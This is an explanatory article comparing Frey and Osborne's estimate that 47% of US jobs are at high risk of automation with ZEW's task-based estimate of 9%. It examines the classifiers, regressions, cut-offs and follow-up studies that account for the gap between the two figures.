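# Automation risk by task or by occupation: ZEW's 9% and Frey and Osborne's 47%

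## How Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk

Economists who study automation risk try to estimate how much of the work people now do could be done by machines. Two estimates for the United States have framed much of the debate. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his colleague Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn of the ZEW research institute in Mannheim linked the same occupational probabilities to a survey of individual workers and arrived at 9%. How much of that gap reflects real differences in what workers do, and how much comes from the statistics?

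A task is one activity at work, such as checking an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that one worker does, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as "cashiers". Automatability is an estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how technically possible it is for machines to do a job or an occupation. Frey and Osborne used "computerisation" to mean automation by computer-controlled equipment. In both studies, "high risk" means an automatability of about 70% or more.

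### Why three bottlenecks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had earlier divided tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine ones, which nobody understands well enough to specify in code. Computers replaced people in the routine tasks. Frey and Osborne thought that computers could now do some non-routine tasks too. Autor and his colleagues had given driving through city traffic as an example of non-routine work in 2003, but Google had autonomous cars on the road by 2010. Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, computers could use pattern recognition to do almost any task outside a few areas that were still hard to automate.

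They put the idea into a simple production function, Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1. Q is output, S is labour in tasks that computers can take over, C is computer capital, and N is labour in tasks that they cannot. Because S and C are simply added together, a cheaper computer can stand in directly for a worker in S. N enters separately, so people doing that work keep their place. The model's forecast therefore hangs on what belongs in N, and Frey and Osborne filled it with three kinds of work, which they called engineering bottlenecks:

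- Perception and manipulation: finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered space, and recovering after dropping one.
- Creative intelligence: producing ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. Novelty is easy to generate; the hard part is stating what counts as valuable clearly enough to program it.
- Social intelligence: negotiating, persuading and caring, all of which call for reading another person's emotions and responding sensibly.

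They never estimated the equation itself. It told them which features of an occupation to look at.

### From 903 occupations to 70 labels

Frey and Osborne took the features from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the typical tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations. Official employment and wage figures use a slightly coarser classification, so they merged the finer entries (accountants with auditors, for example) and averaged their scores. They dropped categories without O*NET data, mostly catch-all "All Other" titles. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

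O*NET contains no measure of automatability, so Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford's Engineering Sciences Department to create one. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, date the workshop to early 2013. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers read O*NET's task list and job description for an occupation and asked whether its tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data," for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave the occupation a 1 if they judged all its tasks automatable and a 0 otherwise. They made some allowance for employers simplifying a task to suit the machine, as builders do when they move construction work into a factory.

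Frey and Osborne labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They marked 37 as automatable (1), including cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, and 33 as not automatable (0), including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

The estimate rests on these 70 answers, and the case for trusting them is mixed. Frey and Osborne said that labelling only the occupations they were sure about guarded against subjective bias. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, objected in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that choosing cases on which everyone agrees does not remove errors that everyone shares. Coelli and Borland doubted some of the labels. O*NET lists giving advice and interviewing staff as part of the work of accountants and auditors, so it is hard to see why every task was judged automatable. They also pointed out that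 the phrase about big data assumes away the work of gathering information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs.

Larger groups of experts judged fewer occupations to be at risk. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists about the same 70 occupations. On average, the AI researchers thought 31 were at risk within two decades and the roboticists 29, compared with the workshop's 37. Walsh did not rerun the model with the new labels, so their effect on the 47% estimate is unknown.

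### Nine attributes and a classifier

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET attributes to stand for the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET attributes |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

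Frey and Osborne used O*NET's "level" rating for eight of the nine job characteristics. This rating uses examples to illustrate points on a scale. For manual dexterity, a low level corresponds to screwing in a light bulb, a medium level to packing oranges into crates at speed, and a high level to open-heart surgery. The rating for the ninth characteristic, cramped work space, records how often workers face it. Coelli and Borland counted 246 characteristics that Frey and Osborne could have chosen from, and found no detailed argument for choosing these nine.

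Nine numbers now describe each occupation, and 70 of the occupations have a label. Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases how to label new ones. It calculates a hidden score, f, for each occupation and converts it to a probability with the logistic formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, and 2.75 gives 94%.

Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process to estimate f, which gives each occupation a score based on its nine attributes. The standard method, logistic regression, makes f a weighted sum of the attributes, so an extra point of originality always changes the score by the same amount. A Gaussian process is more flexible. It starts with a very wide range of smooth functions, assuming that occupations with similar attributes have similar scores, and gives more weight to the functions that fit the labels. An unlabelled occupation's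 probability therefore depends most on the labelled occupations that resemble it, and returns to 50% if none do. A Gaussian process also lets attributes interact. For example, persuasion might matter only in occupations that demand a good deal of originality.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this for 100 random splits. They judged the results mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The version they adopted averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for the linear model.

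The predictions agree well with the labels assigned at the workshop, but this shows only that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine attributes. Labels from experts with a consistent misconception could pass the test just as well. As Walsh noted, nobody has a list of occupations that are actually at risk, so the predictions can't be checked against one.

### What a probability of 94% means

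For the final run, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 labels and computed a probability for all 702 occupations, including the 70 labelled ones. They treated each label as a noisy measurement of an unknown true value, so the model's estimate for an occupation could contradict its label.

Waiters are the clearest case of the workshop and the model disagreeing. The workshop gave them a 0, but the model gave them 94% because, on the nine attributes, they looked much more like the occupations with a 1 than those with a 0. Osborne and Frey (2018) later defended the model's estimate in *Automation and the future of work*, a plain-language account, and cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain that operated without waiters. That one example shows that some restaurants can do without table service, but not that machines can do everything a waiter does. The model may have corrected a mistake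 by the experts, or it may have lacked an attribute they had in mind, and the calculation can't show which.

Conversely, some occupations labelled 1 came out below the 70% high-risk line, including surveyors at 38%, judicial law clerks at 41% and delivery drivers at 69%. In all, 30 of the 37 occupations labelled 1 came out at 70% or above, as did two of the 33 labelled 0 (waiters, and hunters and trappers).

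The probability measures how likely an occupation is, judging by nine attributes, to belong with those the experts labelled automatable. Frey and Osborne defined it as the chance that an occupation is truly automatable, but their only evidence for this was the experts' labels. It is not the share of an occupation's tasks that can be automated. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked whether "87% automatable" means that every task is 87% automatable or that 87% of the tasks are wholly automatable, and they had to add their own assumptions to answer at the task level. The probability is also not a worker's chance of dismissal, which depends on costs, demand and an employer's decisions, none of which are in the model.

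Estimates for individual occupations can be odd. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 96% for compensation and benefits managers but 0.55% for human resources managers, a related occupation. Brandes and Wattenhofer re-estimated the figure for compensation managers from related tasks in other occupations and got 9.1%.

### From 702 probabilities to one share

Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into three bands by their estimated probability of automation and added up the employment in each. Occupations below 30% accounted for 33% of US employment, those between 30% and 70% for 19%, and those above 70% for 47%. The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The high band included most workers in transport, logistics and office support, along with production workers and a large share of those in services, sales and construction. Most work in management, education, health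 care, engineering and the arts fell in the low band.

The estimate counts either all of an occupation's workers as high risk or none of them. Suppose a town has 100 workers: 40 retail salespersons, 30 delivery drivers and 30 nurses. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 92% for the salespersons, 69% for the drivers and 0.9% for the nurses. Only the salespersons are above the 70% cut-off, so 40% of the town's workers count as high risk. If the drivers' probability were 71% instead, that share would rise to 70%, although the average probability across the town would still be about 58%.

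Frey and Osborne did not say how they arrived at the 70% cut-off, and the share of jobs counted as high risk is sensitive to it. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland got a share of 48% with the original cut-off, 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

The share would change even more if most occupations sat near the middle of the scale, but the distribution has two peaks, one near 0% and one near 100%, with few occupations between them. Frey and Osborne read this as a rough forecast of two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau", and in 2018 they attributed the peaks to the model's predictions being justifiably confident. Coelli and Borland thought the shape was more likely an artefact of fitting a logistic-type model to yes-or-no labels that split almost evenly. The AUC can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because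 it depends only on the order of the occupations and would stay the same if every probability moved closer to 50%. There is some outside evidence that the form of the labels matters. In *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) surveyed 35 experts about Austrian occupations and found a much higher share at risk when they modelled yes-or-no verdicts than when they modelled the average of the experts' answers.

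The averages within each band also show that the model in effect separated creative and social work from the rest. Originality averages 51 on O*NET's scale in the low-risk band and 32 in the high-risk band, and social perceptiveness falls from 51 to 37. Manual dexterity, also treated as a bottleneck to automation, gave an occupation little protection, since its average rises from 22 in the low-risk band to 36 in the high-risk band.

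### The limits that Frey and Osborne stated

Frey and Osborne described their figure as the share of employment that computers could potentially replace "from a technological capabilities point of view, over some unspecified number of years". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They used the 2010 mix of jobs and did not try to count new ones. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction". But in the original paper they suggested "perhaps a decade or two" for the high-risk group and called the probability scale "a rough timeline", which helps to explain why so many readers took 47% for a forecast of job losses. A peer-reviewed version, *The future of employment*, appeared online in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in September 2016, and later authors usually cite it as the 2017 article.

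The estimate is also a judgement about the technology of 2013, when "state of the art" meant IBM's Watson and Google's first driverless cars. Frey has since recalled that journalists, software engineers and art directors counted as low-risk, before language models and image generators could do some of their work.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged the remaining limit, which ZEW took up. Their probabilities "do not capture any within-occupation variation", meaning differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation. O*NET gives one profile per occupation, so a waiter who carries plates in a canteen and one who advises on wine and calms angry guests both get the same 94% probability.

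## How ZEW used a survey of workers' tasks to reach 9%

Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) of ZEW estimated automation risk in Germany in two ways in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* ("Applying the Frey/Osborne study to Germany"), a report for the German labour ministry. The first method gave each German occupation Frey and Osborne's probabilities for the matching US occupations. Where a German category matched several American ones, it spread the workers evenly across them. This put 42% of German employees in high-risk occupations. The second method started from what individual employees reported doing at work, and the share fell to 12%. The same task-based calculation gave 9% for the United States.

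A year later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), commissioned by the OECD, extended the task-based calculation to 21 countries. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), a short article in *Economics Letters*, covered the United States again and compared results by occupation with results by job.

### The case against an occupational average

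ZEW's economists had two objections to giving everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. An occupation with a high probability may still include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers in person. Some of its workers may also do much more of these tasks than others.

The point about differences between workers came from Autor and Handel's *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013), which used a representative survey of US workers and found that analytical, routine and manual tasks "vary substantially within and between occupations". Workers' tasks also helped to predict who earned more within an occupation, which suggests that the variation is not just noise in their answers.

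Bonin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PIAAC, the OECD programme behind the Survey of Adult Skills. Interviewers ask workers in many countries the same questions about what they do at work, and test their literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Among US workers, the broad occupational group explained 35% of the variation in physical work for long periods and 23% of the variation in selling. It explained 11% for exchanging information, 7% for influencing people and 4% for solving complex problems. The remaining variation is between people in the same group, but some of it is also between occupations, because each group contains several (sales workers include both cashiers and shop assistants).

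### Matching workers to probabilities

The two sources were also hard to link because the occupational groups in the PIAAC data are broad. Frey and Osborne had probabilities for 702 occupations, while PIAAC places each worker in one of about 40 two-digit groups. A record may show that someone is a personal service worker but not whether she is a waiter, a cook or a hairdresser, so several probabilities could apply to her.

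Bonin and colleagues kept all of these candidates and estimated which was most likely to be right, using an algorithm that Joseph Ibrahim had published in 1990 for regressions with missing data. Taking the average or median would have been simpler, but when they tried medians on US data, very high and very low probabilities became rarer.

ZEW's researchers began by copying each US worker in the survey once for every automation probability that could apply. The copies have the same tasks and characteristics but different probabilities. Their weights add up to one person, so a worker with four possible probabilities starts as four copies weighted 1/4 each. The researchers multiplied these weights by the survey's own, which make the sample represent the workforce.

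A regression across all the copies then relates the probabilities to the workers' characteristics:

y_ij = Σ_n β_n x_in + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the jth candidate probability for worker i, x_in is the worker's nth characteristic, β_n is the coefficient for its influence, and ε_ij is the error. Because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, ZEW used a fractional-response model, which converts the weighted sum of characteristics into a value between those limits. Such models usually use the same logistic formula as Frey and Osborne, with the weighted sum in place of their score f. All copies of a worker have the same characteristics, so they have the same prediction, ŷ_i.

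The algorithm next compares that prediction with each candidate and recalculates the weights:

w_ij = f(ŷ_i − y_ij) / Σ_j f(ŷ_i − y_ij)

The function f is the standard normal density, a bell curve with its peak at zero, so candidates closer to the prediction get more weight. ZEW then ran the regression again with the new weights and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. The method relies on groups whose members nearly all have similar probabilities, such as health professionals at the low end and accounting clerks at the high end. The regression uses the link between tasks and probabilities in these groups to weight the candidates in ambiguous groups.

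How strongly the weighting favours the closest candidates depends on the unit in which the gap ŷ − y enters the bell curve, which neither the annex to the 2015 report nor the 2016 paper gives. Suppose a worker has a prediction of 70% and candidates of 20%, 60% and 95%. If the gaps are fractions (0.5, 0.1 and 0.25), the new weights are 31%, 35% and 34%, close to a third each. If they are percentage points (50, 10 and 25), the 60% candidate gets practically all the weight.

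Bonin and colleagues reported that the weighting improved the matching only to a limited extent. They said this was because people in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk did many of the same things as people in low-risk ones, and they called this a central conclusion of the report. They may be right, but measuring the gaps as fractions would also have left the weights almost equal, however much the workers' tasks differed.

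### What moves a worker's probability

ZEW wanted to know what share of their time workers spent on each task, but PIAAC records only how often they did each one. Arntz and colleagues therefore turned "less than once a month" into 1/30, "less than once a week" into 1/7, and so on, then divided each task's value by the worker's total. If a worker sells every day, negotiates less than once a week, gives presentations less than once a month and has no other tasks, the shares come to 85%, 12% and 3%, counting "every day" as 1. The conversion assumes that nobody does two tasks at once. It also treats frequency as duration, so ten minutes of selling a day counts as much as eight hours.

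The regression includes 25 of these shares. It also includes age, gender, education, income, test scores, how much the worker cooperates with others, and features of the employer and the job. These are some of the task coefficients for the United States:

| Share of work time spent on | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Selling | 2.782 |
| Using fingers or hands | 1.085 |
| Exchanging information | 0.806 |
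| Training others | −2.886 |
| Using a programming language | −4.515 |
| Influencing people | −4.522 |
| Reading books | −4.670 |
| Presenting | −4.884 |

A positive coefficient means that more time on the task goes with higher automatability. If a worker moves 5 percentage points of work time from selling to influencing people, less selling changes the log-odds (the weighted sum before its conversion to a probability) by −0.05 × 2.782, or −0.139. More influencing changes them by 0.05 × −4.522, or −0.226. The total change is −0.365. For a worker who started at 75%, the logistic formula gives a new probability of about 68%, which no longer counts as high-risk. This is a large shift in work time, because the average US worker in the sample spends 1.8% of it on selling and 3.0% on influencing.

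The coefficients reflect Frey and Osborne's judgements about occupations. The coefficient for selling is strongly positive, although selling usually involves talking to people, which ZEW regarded as hard to automate. This is most likely because Frey and Osborne gave many sales occupations high probabilities of automation. Negotiating, one of Frey and Osborne's nine bottleneck attributes, has no statistically clear effect.

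To get figures for other countries, Arntz and colleagues applied the US coefficients to each foreign worker's answers. They had to assume that the same tasks are equally automatable everywhere, but no longer that a German clerk does the same work as an American one. Where a country's data lacked a few of the variables, they re-estimated the US model without those variables, which made a noticeable difference only for the version used for Canada.

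### The results

In the United States, 9% of workers had an automatability of at least 70%. The mean was 38% and the median was 35%. Frey and Osborne had found peaks near 0% and 100%, but these moved towards the middle, with far fewer workers at either extreme. Arntz and colleagues attributed this shift to hard-to-automate tasks in supposedly high-risk occupations, although a regression that explains only part of the variation also pulls predictions towards the middle.

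The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. The order of the countries depends on the measure used. For example, Spain had the same mean and median as the United States, but 12% of its workers were above the cut-off.

Differences in workers' occupations explained little of the variation between countries, while differences in education explained more. Austria's high-risk share was about 3 percentage points above the US share because more of its workers had low or medium qualifications. At a given level of education, Austrians did less automatable work than Americans. High-risk shares also tended to be lower in countries where work involved more communication and in those that had invested more in information technology. Arntz and colleagues suggested that firms in countries with more of this investment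 had already automated some of the easier tasks, so a high share may partly reflect automation that has yet to happen.

Within every country, the risk fell steeply with education. In the United States, 44% of workers with only lower secondary education were at high risk, compared with 19% of those with upper secondary education and 1% or less of those with a university degree. By income, the US share at high risk was 19% in the lowest tenth, 31% in the next 15%, 17% in the second quarter, 8% in the third quarter and 0% in the top quarter. These differences don't come from tasks alone, because the regression also uses education and income as predictors.

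### Why the like-for-like comparison starts at 38%

The drop from 47% to 9% reflects both a change of method and a change from occupations to individual jobs. In their 2017 article, Arntz and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the second change and reported that, other things being equal, it lowered the US share at high risk from 38% to 9%. This 38% is the share of workers above the 70% cut-off when everyone in an occupation gets the same value. The mean automatability in the 2016 paper is also 38%, but the match is a coincidence.

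*Digitalization and the Future of Work* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2019) explains the new starting point of 38%. ZEW took the median of each task within each occupation in PIAAC and put this "typical" profile into its own regression model, rather than using Frey and Osborne's probabilities. It then got 9% by putting each worker's actual tasks into the same model. On this reading, data and method account for the 9 percentage points between 47% and 38%, and differences between workers in the same occupation account for the other 29.

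Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) argued in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* that individual differences lower the share so much, even though they could also push some workers above the cut-off, because workers specialise in different niches that are hard to automate and a typical profile misses these niches. For example, three colleagues might each be at 75% without their niche. One spends 10% of her time influencing people, another spends 10% of his training others, and the third spends 10% presenting. If we ignore the tasks that this time replaces, ZEW's coefficients put them at about 66%, 69% and 65%, all below the cut-off. But the median time spent on each of these tasks is zero, because two of the three colleagues never do it. The median profile therefore stays at 75%, and the occupation-based count puts all three at high risk.

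The example also shows that the result depends heavily on using the median. A profile built from averages would include 3.3% of work time for each niche and give about 67%, matching the individual results. The fall from 38% to 9% is evidence that median profiles leave out hard-to-automate work, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall would remain with a different kind of average.

ZEW also gave two examples from a separate US survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, which records detailed occupations. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespersons a 92% probability, but only 4% of them worked with neither.

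Bookkeepers differ in whether they work with other people, and an occupational average hides this. Almost all salespersons (96%) work with other people, so if their 92% estimated risk of automation is too high, the error is in the estimate for the whole occupation. The survey figures for the two occupations don't show how much time this contact takes or whether a machine could replace it.

### Why even 9% is not a forecast

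Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons for not reading their estimate as expected job losses. The first is that costs, regulation and public resistance, which Frey and Osborne had left out, slow firms' adoption of new technology. On a World Bank blog, the ZEW economists added that people might not accept machines as waiters even where the technology exists. In a 2015 survey of German firms, only 18% knew of "Industrie 4.0", the government's project for digitally connected factories, and 4% had started such a project or were about to. The ZEW economists also suspected that the experts at Frey and Osborne's workshop had overrated the technology. If so, the 9% is also too high, because it comes from the same probabilities.

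When a machine takes over some of a job's tasks, the worker may also spend more time on the rest. Arntz and colleagues cited the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener's study of Germany between 1979 and 1999, when routine mental work declined sharply. Almost all of that decline came from people doing different work within their occupations, and less than 1% came from the shrinking of occupations that involved a lot of routine mental work.

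ZEW's estimate, like Frey and Osborne's, leaves out new jobs. Producing the technology takes workers, and lower costs can raise demand for a firm's products and therefore for its workers. Arntz and colleagues cited an estimate that computerisation created a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. That estimate concerns an earlier technology, and some workers can suffer heavy losses despite a net gain. ZEW's economists thought large overall job losses unlikely, but expected people with few qualifications to bear most of the burden of adjusting, because their current tasks were the easiest to automate and the new ones might be too demanding.

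## Whether differences in tasks explain the gap

Arntz and colleagues gave two reasons for the fall from 47% to 9%. Occupations rated high-risk include tasks that are hard to automate, and workers in the same occupation do different tasks. The first reason can hold without the second. Even if every salesperson spent the same share of the day advising customers, Frey and Osborne's 92% for that occupation could still be far too high, because advising customers is hard to automate.

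ZEW's finding that 96% of salespersons work with other people therefore supports only the claim about hard tasks.

Differences between workers in the same occupation can raise or lower the high-risk share. Suppose an occupation's average automation risk is 75%, with half its workers at 85% and half at 65%. Rating each worker separately, instead of the occupation as a whole, cuts its high-risk share from 100% to 50%. If the average is 65%, with the same spread, the share rises from zero to 50%.

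ZEW's regression can't reveal that Frey and Osborne overrated an occupation, because their probabilities are the values it tries to predict.

### The pull towards the middle

There is also a statistical reason for the fall. A regression predicts the average value for people with the same characteristics, so unless the predictors are perfect, its predictions vary less than the values it was fitted to.

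If half the workers in a group have a 95% risk of automation and half have a 5% risk, and the survey answers don't help distinguish them, the best prediction for every worker is 50%. The mean stays the same, but the high-risk share falls from half to zero.

Better predictors can reverse this suddenly. Suppose one survey question sorts workers into the correct half 70% of the time. Workers who answer "yes" then get a prediction of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%, and those who answer "no" get 32%, so nobody passes the 70% cut-off. If the question is right 75% of the time, the predictions become 72.5% and 27.5%, and half the group counts as high risk again.

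ZEW's predictions would therefore bunch in the middle whether or not colleagues do different work.

The accountancy and consulting firm PwC tested how much this matters in *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), by the machine-learning specialist Richard Berriman and the economist John Hawksworth. They first rebuilt ZEW's data set and reproduced its US distribution, then re-ran ZEW's algorithm with three sets of predictors, each more accurate than the last. With each improvement, the predictions spread out towards Frey and Osborne's two peaks, and the share of jobs at high risk rose. Berriman and Hawksworth concluded that ZEW's concentration of jobs at moderate risk was "more an artefact of their methodology than a true representation of the data".

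For its own estimate, PwC used ZEW's algorithm only to weight the candidate probabilities for each worker, and trained a separate classifier to make the predictions. It estimated that 38% of jobs were at high risk in the US, 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan. ZEW's figure for the UK was 10%.

PwC sells advice to businesses, and other researchers can check little of its analysis because the technical annex doesn't name the classifier, list the three sets of predictors or report their accuracy. The re-runs are still good evidence that the 9% depends on how well the survey answers predict Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

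They are much weaker evidence for 38%. Frey and Osborne assign one probability to each occupation, so a model that predicted these probabilities perfectly would give everyone in an occupation the same value and reproduce the occupation-based result. When a model gives a bookkeeper 60% and Frey and Osborne give her occupation 98%, the difference may be an error, or she may do less automatable work than other bookkeepers. ZEW's interpretation is right only if many of these differences are real, while PwC treated them mostly as errors. Settling the matter would require labels for individual jobs, which nobody has.

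The closest ZEW comes to an answer is its comparison of median tasks (38%) with workers' own tasks (9%). Both figures come from the same regression, so its imperfect fit can't fully explain the difference between them. But when Arntz and colleagues explained the gap in 2019, they didn't discuss the pull towards the middle, and they mentioned PwC only as one source of high estimates.

### The OECD's own estimate

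Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, made a new estimate for the OECD. They used the workshop's original yes-or-no labels for 70 occupations, whereas ZEW had used the probabilities for all 702. They also had 440 occupational categories instead of ZEW's 40 or so, and chose survey questions that matched the engineering bottlenecks. They fitted a logistic regression to data on Canadian workers, because Canada's sample was large and had detailed occupational codes, and then applied the coefficients to the other countries.

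Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%) and that another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The median job had a 48% probability. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. ZEW had estimated 10% for Norway and 11% for Slovakia.

Nedelkoska and Quintini considered the finer codes and the bottleneck questions improvements that brought their estimate closer to the experts' original assessment. Yet their US figure was 10%, almost the same as ZEW's. The difference between the headline averages of 14% and 9% is therefore little evidence about the United States, and partly reflects the different sets of countries.

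Pouliakas (*Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, 2018) applied a similar method to data from the European Skills and Jobs Survey and found that about 14% of adult workers in the EU were at very high risk. Low estimates are therefore not limited to studies that use PIAAC.

Arntz and colleagues took both results to confirm that occupation-based studies overestimate automatability. But both studies also use a statistical model to predict automatability from survey answers, so their estimates could be pulled towards the middle in the same way. About half of the 70 workshop labels are 1s, so a model with weak predictors would give most workers an automatability near 50%. One would expect a median like the OECD's 48% from such a model, but also if most jobs really were a mixture of tasks that are easy and hard to automate.

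A German study avoids this problem. As Arntz and colleagues describe it, Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes classified about 8,000 tasks by hand as automatable or not, then calculated the automatable share of tasks in each of about 4,000 occupations. They found 15% of German workers in the high-risk group, close to ZEW's 12%. Arntz and colleagues suggested that such narrow occupations nearly describe individual jobs. The result also fits the simpler claim that most occupations include tasks that are hard to automate, since Dengler and Matthes gave everyone in an occupation the same value. However, that value is a share of tasks, not a probability like Frey and Osborne's.

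### Frey and Osborne's reply

Frey and Osborne replied to both ZEW and the OECD in April 2018. They objected that ZEW had predicted automatability from workers' sex, age, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD would seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. Frey and Osborne had found that people in automatable occupations tended to have less education and lower pay, and they said ZEW had used these outcomes as inputs.

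Of the 42 predictors in ZEW's US regression, 25 are shares of work time spent on particular tasks, and several others describe the job or the employer, so the objection that ZEW relied mainly on workers' personal characteristics is wrong. But it has some force for education. If a man's predicted automation risk is 75%, the prediction for a woman who is otherwise the same is less than one percentage point lower. If the prediction is 75% for a worker with the lowest level of schooling, it is about 65% for a university graduate who does exactly the same tasks.

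Education may partly stand in for differences in work that the survey misses, since two people who both solve complex problems every week may be solving very different ones. But the taxi driver's degree changes her estimated automation risk even though her work stays the same.

PwC's estimate has the same weakness. PwC found that British workers in retail and wholesale did a broadly similar mix of tasks to those in health and social work, yet it put 44% of the first group and 17% of the second at high risk, mainly because the two sectors have different educational requirements.

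Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD's share of jobs at high risk might be higher than ZEW's because the OECD left out demographic variables. The US figures, 10% from the OECD and 9% from ZEW, are so close that they don't support this much. Leaving out variables could even lower the share if the remaining ones predict less well.

#### How much colleagues differ

Osborne and Frey also thought that variation within occupations "probably plays a minor role", because a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. They asked the OECD to publish the distribution of risk within each occupation.

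Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training, Automation, and Wages*, later calculated such distributions by applying Nedelkoska and Quintini's coefficients to the answers of more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries. Within an occupation, the standard deviation of automation risk averaged 16.7 percentage points with two-digit occupational groups and 16.9 points with four-digit codes, which only some countries report. The spread therefore doesn't seem to come from using broad groups that combine different occupations, such as waiters and hairdressers.

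Food preparation assistants had the highest average risk of any group, at 61%, and managers in production and services had the lowest. But 5% of these assistants had a risk as low as the average manager's.

Some of this spread must be error. Workers report how often they do a task on a five-point scale, and two cashiers with the same duties may answer differently. Falck and colleagues also looked at Germans who answered a second survey about three and a half years later. If a worker's risk was high in the first survey, it tended to fall relative to that of others, especially others in the same occupation. The researchers took this as a sign that tasks were converging. Random errors in the first survey would produce the same pattern, because someone who scores unusually high by chance is likely to score lower next time.

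Some of the spread in estimated risk within occupations is real, since workers with a lower estimated risk earned more than others in the same country, industry and occupation. Calling the differences in tasks "minor" therefore looks too strong, at least for the workforce as a whole, though taxi drivers may still be as alike as Frey and Osborne supposed.

*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) adapted an index of occupations' exposure to AI to reflect workers' own tasks. Exposure in low-income countries was about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation did different work in different countries. This supports ZEW's decision not to assume that a clerk does the same job everywhere, but it is weaker evidence of differences between clerks in the same country.

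#### Simplified tasks and held-out labels

Osborne and Frey argued that even if workers in the same occupation do different tasks, firms can simplify the work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in developed countries eventually adopted the tractor.

Tasks that are hard to automate today may not protect a job permanently, because the job can be redesigned. ZEW's regression uses each worker's existing tasks and can't account for such changes. But redesign can also benefit employees. Arntz and colleagues cite the economist James Bessen's account of US bank tellers, whose numbers rose as cash machines spread. The machines took over some of their tasks, and the tellers became more valuable in others, such as dealing with small-business customers.

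Finally, Osborne and Frey proposed judging models by how well they predict workshop labels withheld during training, and said that their non-linear model did substantially better than the OECD's linear one. That is a good reason to prefer their model for predicting how the workshop would have labelled an occupation. But the test can't show whether workers in the same occupation differ, because each label covers a whole occupation. It also can't show how many jobs belong above 70%, because the measure they used, the AUC, only measures how well a model ranks occupations.

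### Yes-or-no labels and average opinions

In the published version of their Austrian study (2023, with Jan Kluge), Stephany and Lorenz test the choice of model and the variation in tasks side by side. They had surveyed experts on whether technology would replace a significant part of each occupation's typical tasks within ten years, and they used the answers in two ways.

For the yes-or-no model, they kept only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. They coded general office clerks, for whom exactly 75% said yes, as 1 and excluded accountants, for whom 63% did. The other was a fractional model, like ZEW's, and used the experts' average answers, so clerks were coded as 0.75 and accountants as 0.63. Both models used individual workers' tasks and characteristics from PIAAC.

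The yes-or-no model put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk, and the fractional model put 12% there. Replacing workers' own tasks with the median for their occupation raised the fractional model's share from 12% to 20%. The choice of labels and model therefore changed the result by 33 percentage points, compared with 8 for the variation in tasks within occupations.

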